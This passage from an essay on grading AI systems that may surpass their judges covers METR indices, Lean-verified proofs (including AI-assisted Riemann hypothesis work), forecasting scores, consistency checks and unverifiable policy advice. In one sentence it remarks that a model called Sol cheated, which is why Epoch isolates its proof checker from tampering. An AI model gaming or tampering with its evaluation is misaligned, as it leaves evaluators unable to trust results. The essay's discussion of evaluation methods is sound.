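The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR, using Anthropic's version of the index, found that the company's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio doesn't depend on the choice of units, because doubling every score would leave it unchanged. It doesn't show whether the models perform better or worse than people, or how much more useful they have become.

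Some analysts convert the index into human time by fitting it to METR's horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the results with data on real work inside AI companies and found them 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times longer than Google's. He takes this as evidence that well-known forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. The ratios show that converting the index's points into hours is unreliable, but not that the index ranks models wrongly, because they mix several things together, including the difference between clean tests and messy jobs.

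Epoch could place people on the index by giving them the same benchmarks. But their position would depend on which benchmarks Epoch included, just as the AGI score depends on how its domains are weighted.

### Machine-checked proofs

Grading a system that surpasses its judges requires a check that doesn't depend on the judges being better at the task. Lean provides such a check for mathematics. Even when finding a proof takes extraordinary ability, a computer can mechanically check whether each step follows from the previous ones.

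For the Erdős set, for example, Epoch uses a program called Comparator, which compiles Epoch's own statement of a conjecture and the model's submission, each in isolation. Comparator accepts the submission only if it proves exactly the same statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes Lean's kernel, the core program that checks the logic. Epoch still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the barrier that keeps the model from tampering with them. The barrier seems justified, given that Sol cheated.

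Somebody also has to translate the conjecture into Lean correctly. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A careless translator might ask for infinitely many pairs of different primes $p$ and $q$ with $p - q \le 2$, forgetting to require that $p$ be larger. Then 3 and 101 would qualify, as would infinitely many other pairs, because 3 − 101 is −98. Lean would accept a short, valid proof of this statement, but the real conjecture would remain open. Bloom therefore reviewed each statement that Epoch had translated by machine.

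The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, about 17 million lines of Lean, has now been through this kind of check. The day after he announced it, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared it correct. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that the statement matched the original hypothesis and that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions, and they ran several independently written checkers to protect against a bug in any one of them. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

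Nobody fully understands the proof yet, including Alpöge. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, says that reading an ordinary paper should leave a mathematician with a deep understanding of why something is true. A successful computer check makes him expect that the proof would satisfy him too, but he would still have to work through it. Anthropic made that easier by using Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, thezvi reports in *AI #196*, though that is still 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page.

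The proof is hard to use as a grade for Claude alone. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach before Claude made advances involving some mathematics beyond his command. The Erdős set is better suited to grading a single model, because each model works by itself under the same limits.

### What Lean leaves to mathematicians

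On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. The manuscripts solved many of the Erdős conjectures. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

Mathematicians have to check a manuscript by hand if it has no Lean proof. If each check took one specialist 40 hours, 722 manuscripts would take more than 14 years of full-time work. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted in November that confirming OpenAI's solutions could take some time.

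A manuscript with a Lean proof spares reviewers most of the work of checking the argument, though they still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the claim in the text. Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or worth having. A machine could prove a million statements about the digits of large numbers that would not interest any mathematician, so counting verified proofs would be a poor way to grade it.

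Epoch faced the same question in another of its collections, Open Problems, whose solutions a program can verify. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch sorts these problems by significance based on the opinions of mathematicians, mostly members of its editorial board. Because they rate the problems in advance, a model's own account of why its result matters can't influence the ratings. This approach works less well for OpenAI's release because OpenAI selected what to publish.

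### Predictions that come true

Outside mathematics, researchers can sometimes check an answer by measurement or physical testing. Biologists can compare a predicted protein structure with one that a laboratory measures later, even if none of them could have predicted the structure themselves. Engineers can build a proposed design and test whether it works.

Testers need many forecasts to measure skill at predicting uncertain events. A common measure is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If each event has a 90% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 90% averages 0.09, and one who always says 80% averages 0.10. Luck affects the score on a single event far more than this difference does, so testers need about 144 independent forecasts before the better forecaster's expected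 lead is twice its standard error.

That is easy for forecasts of tomorrow's weather in 144 distant towns, but slow for forecasts of anything that takes years. It is also hard to be sure the forecasts are independent, since one recession could make a hundred of them wrong at once.

### Consistency checks

Testers can find some mistakes without waiting for the outcome, by looking for answers that can't all be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this method and tried it on chess, with the mirror-image test, and on forecasting and legal decisions.

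When researchers asked GPT-4 to predict sports records for a series of years, some of its predicted records got worse over time, which is impossible for a record. An AI judge refused bail to a defendant, then granted it once the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. Anyone could spot these errors without knowing the future record or the right decision on bail. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the results no longer describe current AI, but the method of checking answers for contradictions doesn't depend on the model.

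Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a score in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. In their example, a forecaster gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. If the forecaster would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar when a given party wins, someone can sell them a bet on each party for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most a dollar. The guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency. They found that more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores once the results were known, so the check offers some early evidence about accuracy.

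Failing a consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but passing is weak evidence for a high grade. A forecaster who gives 50% to every yes-or-no question and 50% to its opposite passes the check but is useless. A company could also train a model to be consistent without making it any wiser.

### Advice on pensions

Some work can't be adequately checked. Suppose a government asks an AI system whether to raise the pension age from 67 to 70 by 2045, and the system recommends a different plan, with 200 pages of reasons. Even if the system is better at this than any economist, the government has no adequate way to check its recommendation.

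Lean could verify the arithmetic, but no formal statement captures what makes a pension policy good. The plan's main effects will appear over decades, after the government that asked for it has left office. As with the hospital's reorganisation, nobody can go back and try the other plan. If a country reformed its pensions once a decade, collecting 144 results would take 1,440 years.

Testers could reword the question or swap the order of the options, and they should worry if the system's recommendation changes. But a consistent recommendation may still be bad. Economists could read the 200 pages and find errors of fact, but by assumption they are worse at the task than the system, so they might reject a good plan just because it is unfamiliar. Part of their disagreement would also be about how to weigh a comfortable retirement for today's workers against lower taxes for their children, which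 data can't settle.

The best available approach is probably to grade the parts that someone can check. The system could build up a record by forecasting next year's birth rate, employment among people in their sixties and the cost of the current scheme in many countries. Testers could also ask it about old reforms whose results are known, though it has probably read about them. A good record would be a reason to take its advice more seriously. But the grade would still be for forecasting, and calling the system "better than any economist at pension policy" would assume that the two abilities go together.

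The same difficulty affects setting a company's long-term strategy, raising a child and choosing which scientific question to spend a career on. In each case, the results come late, happen only once and depend on what people value. A system could already be better than everyone at one of these tasks, and testers would have no reliable way to find out.
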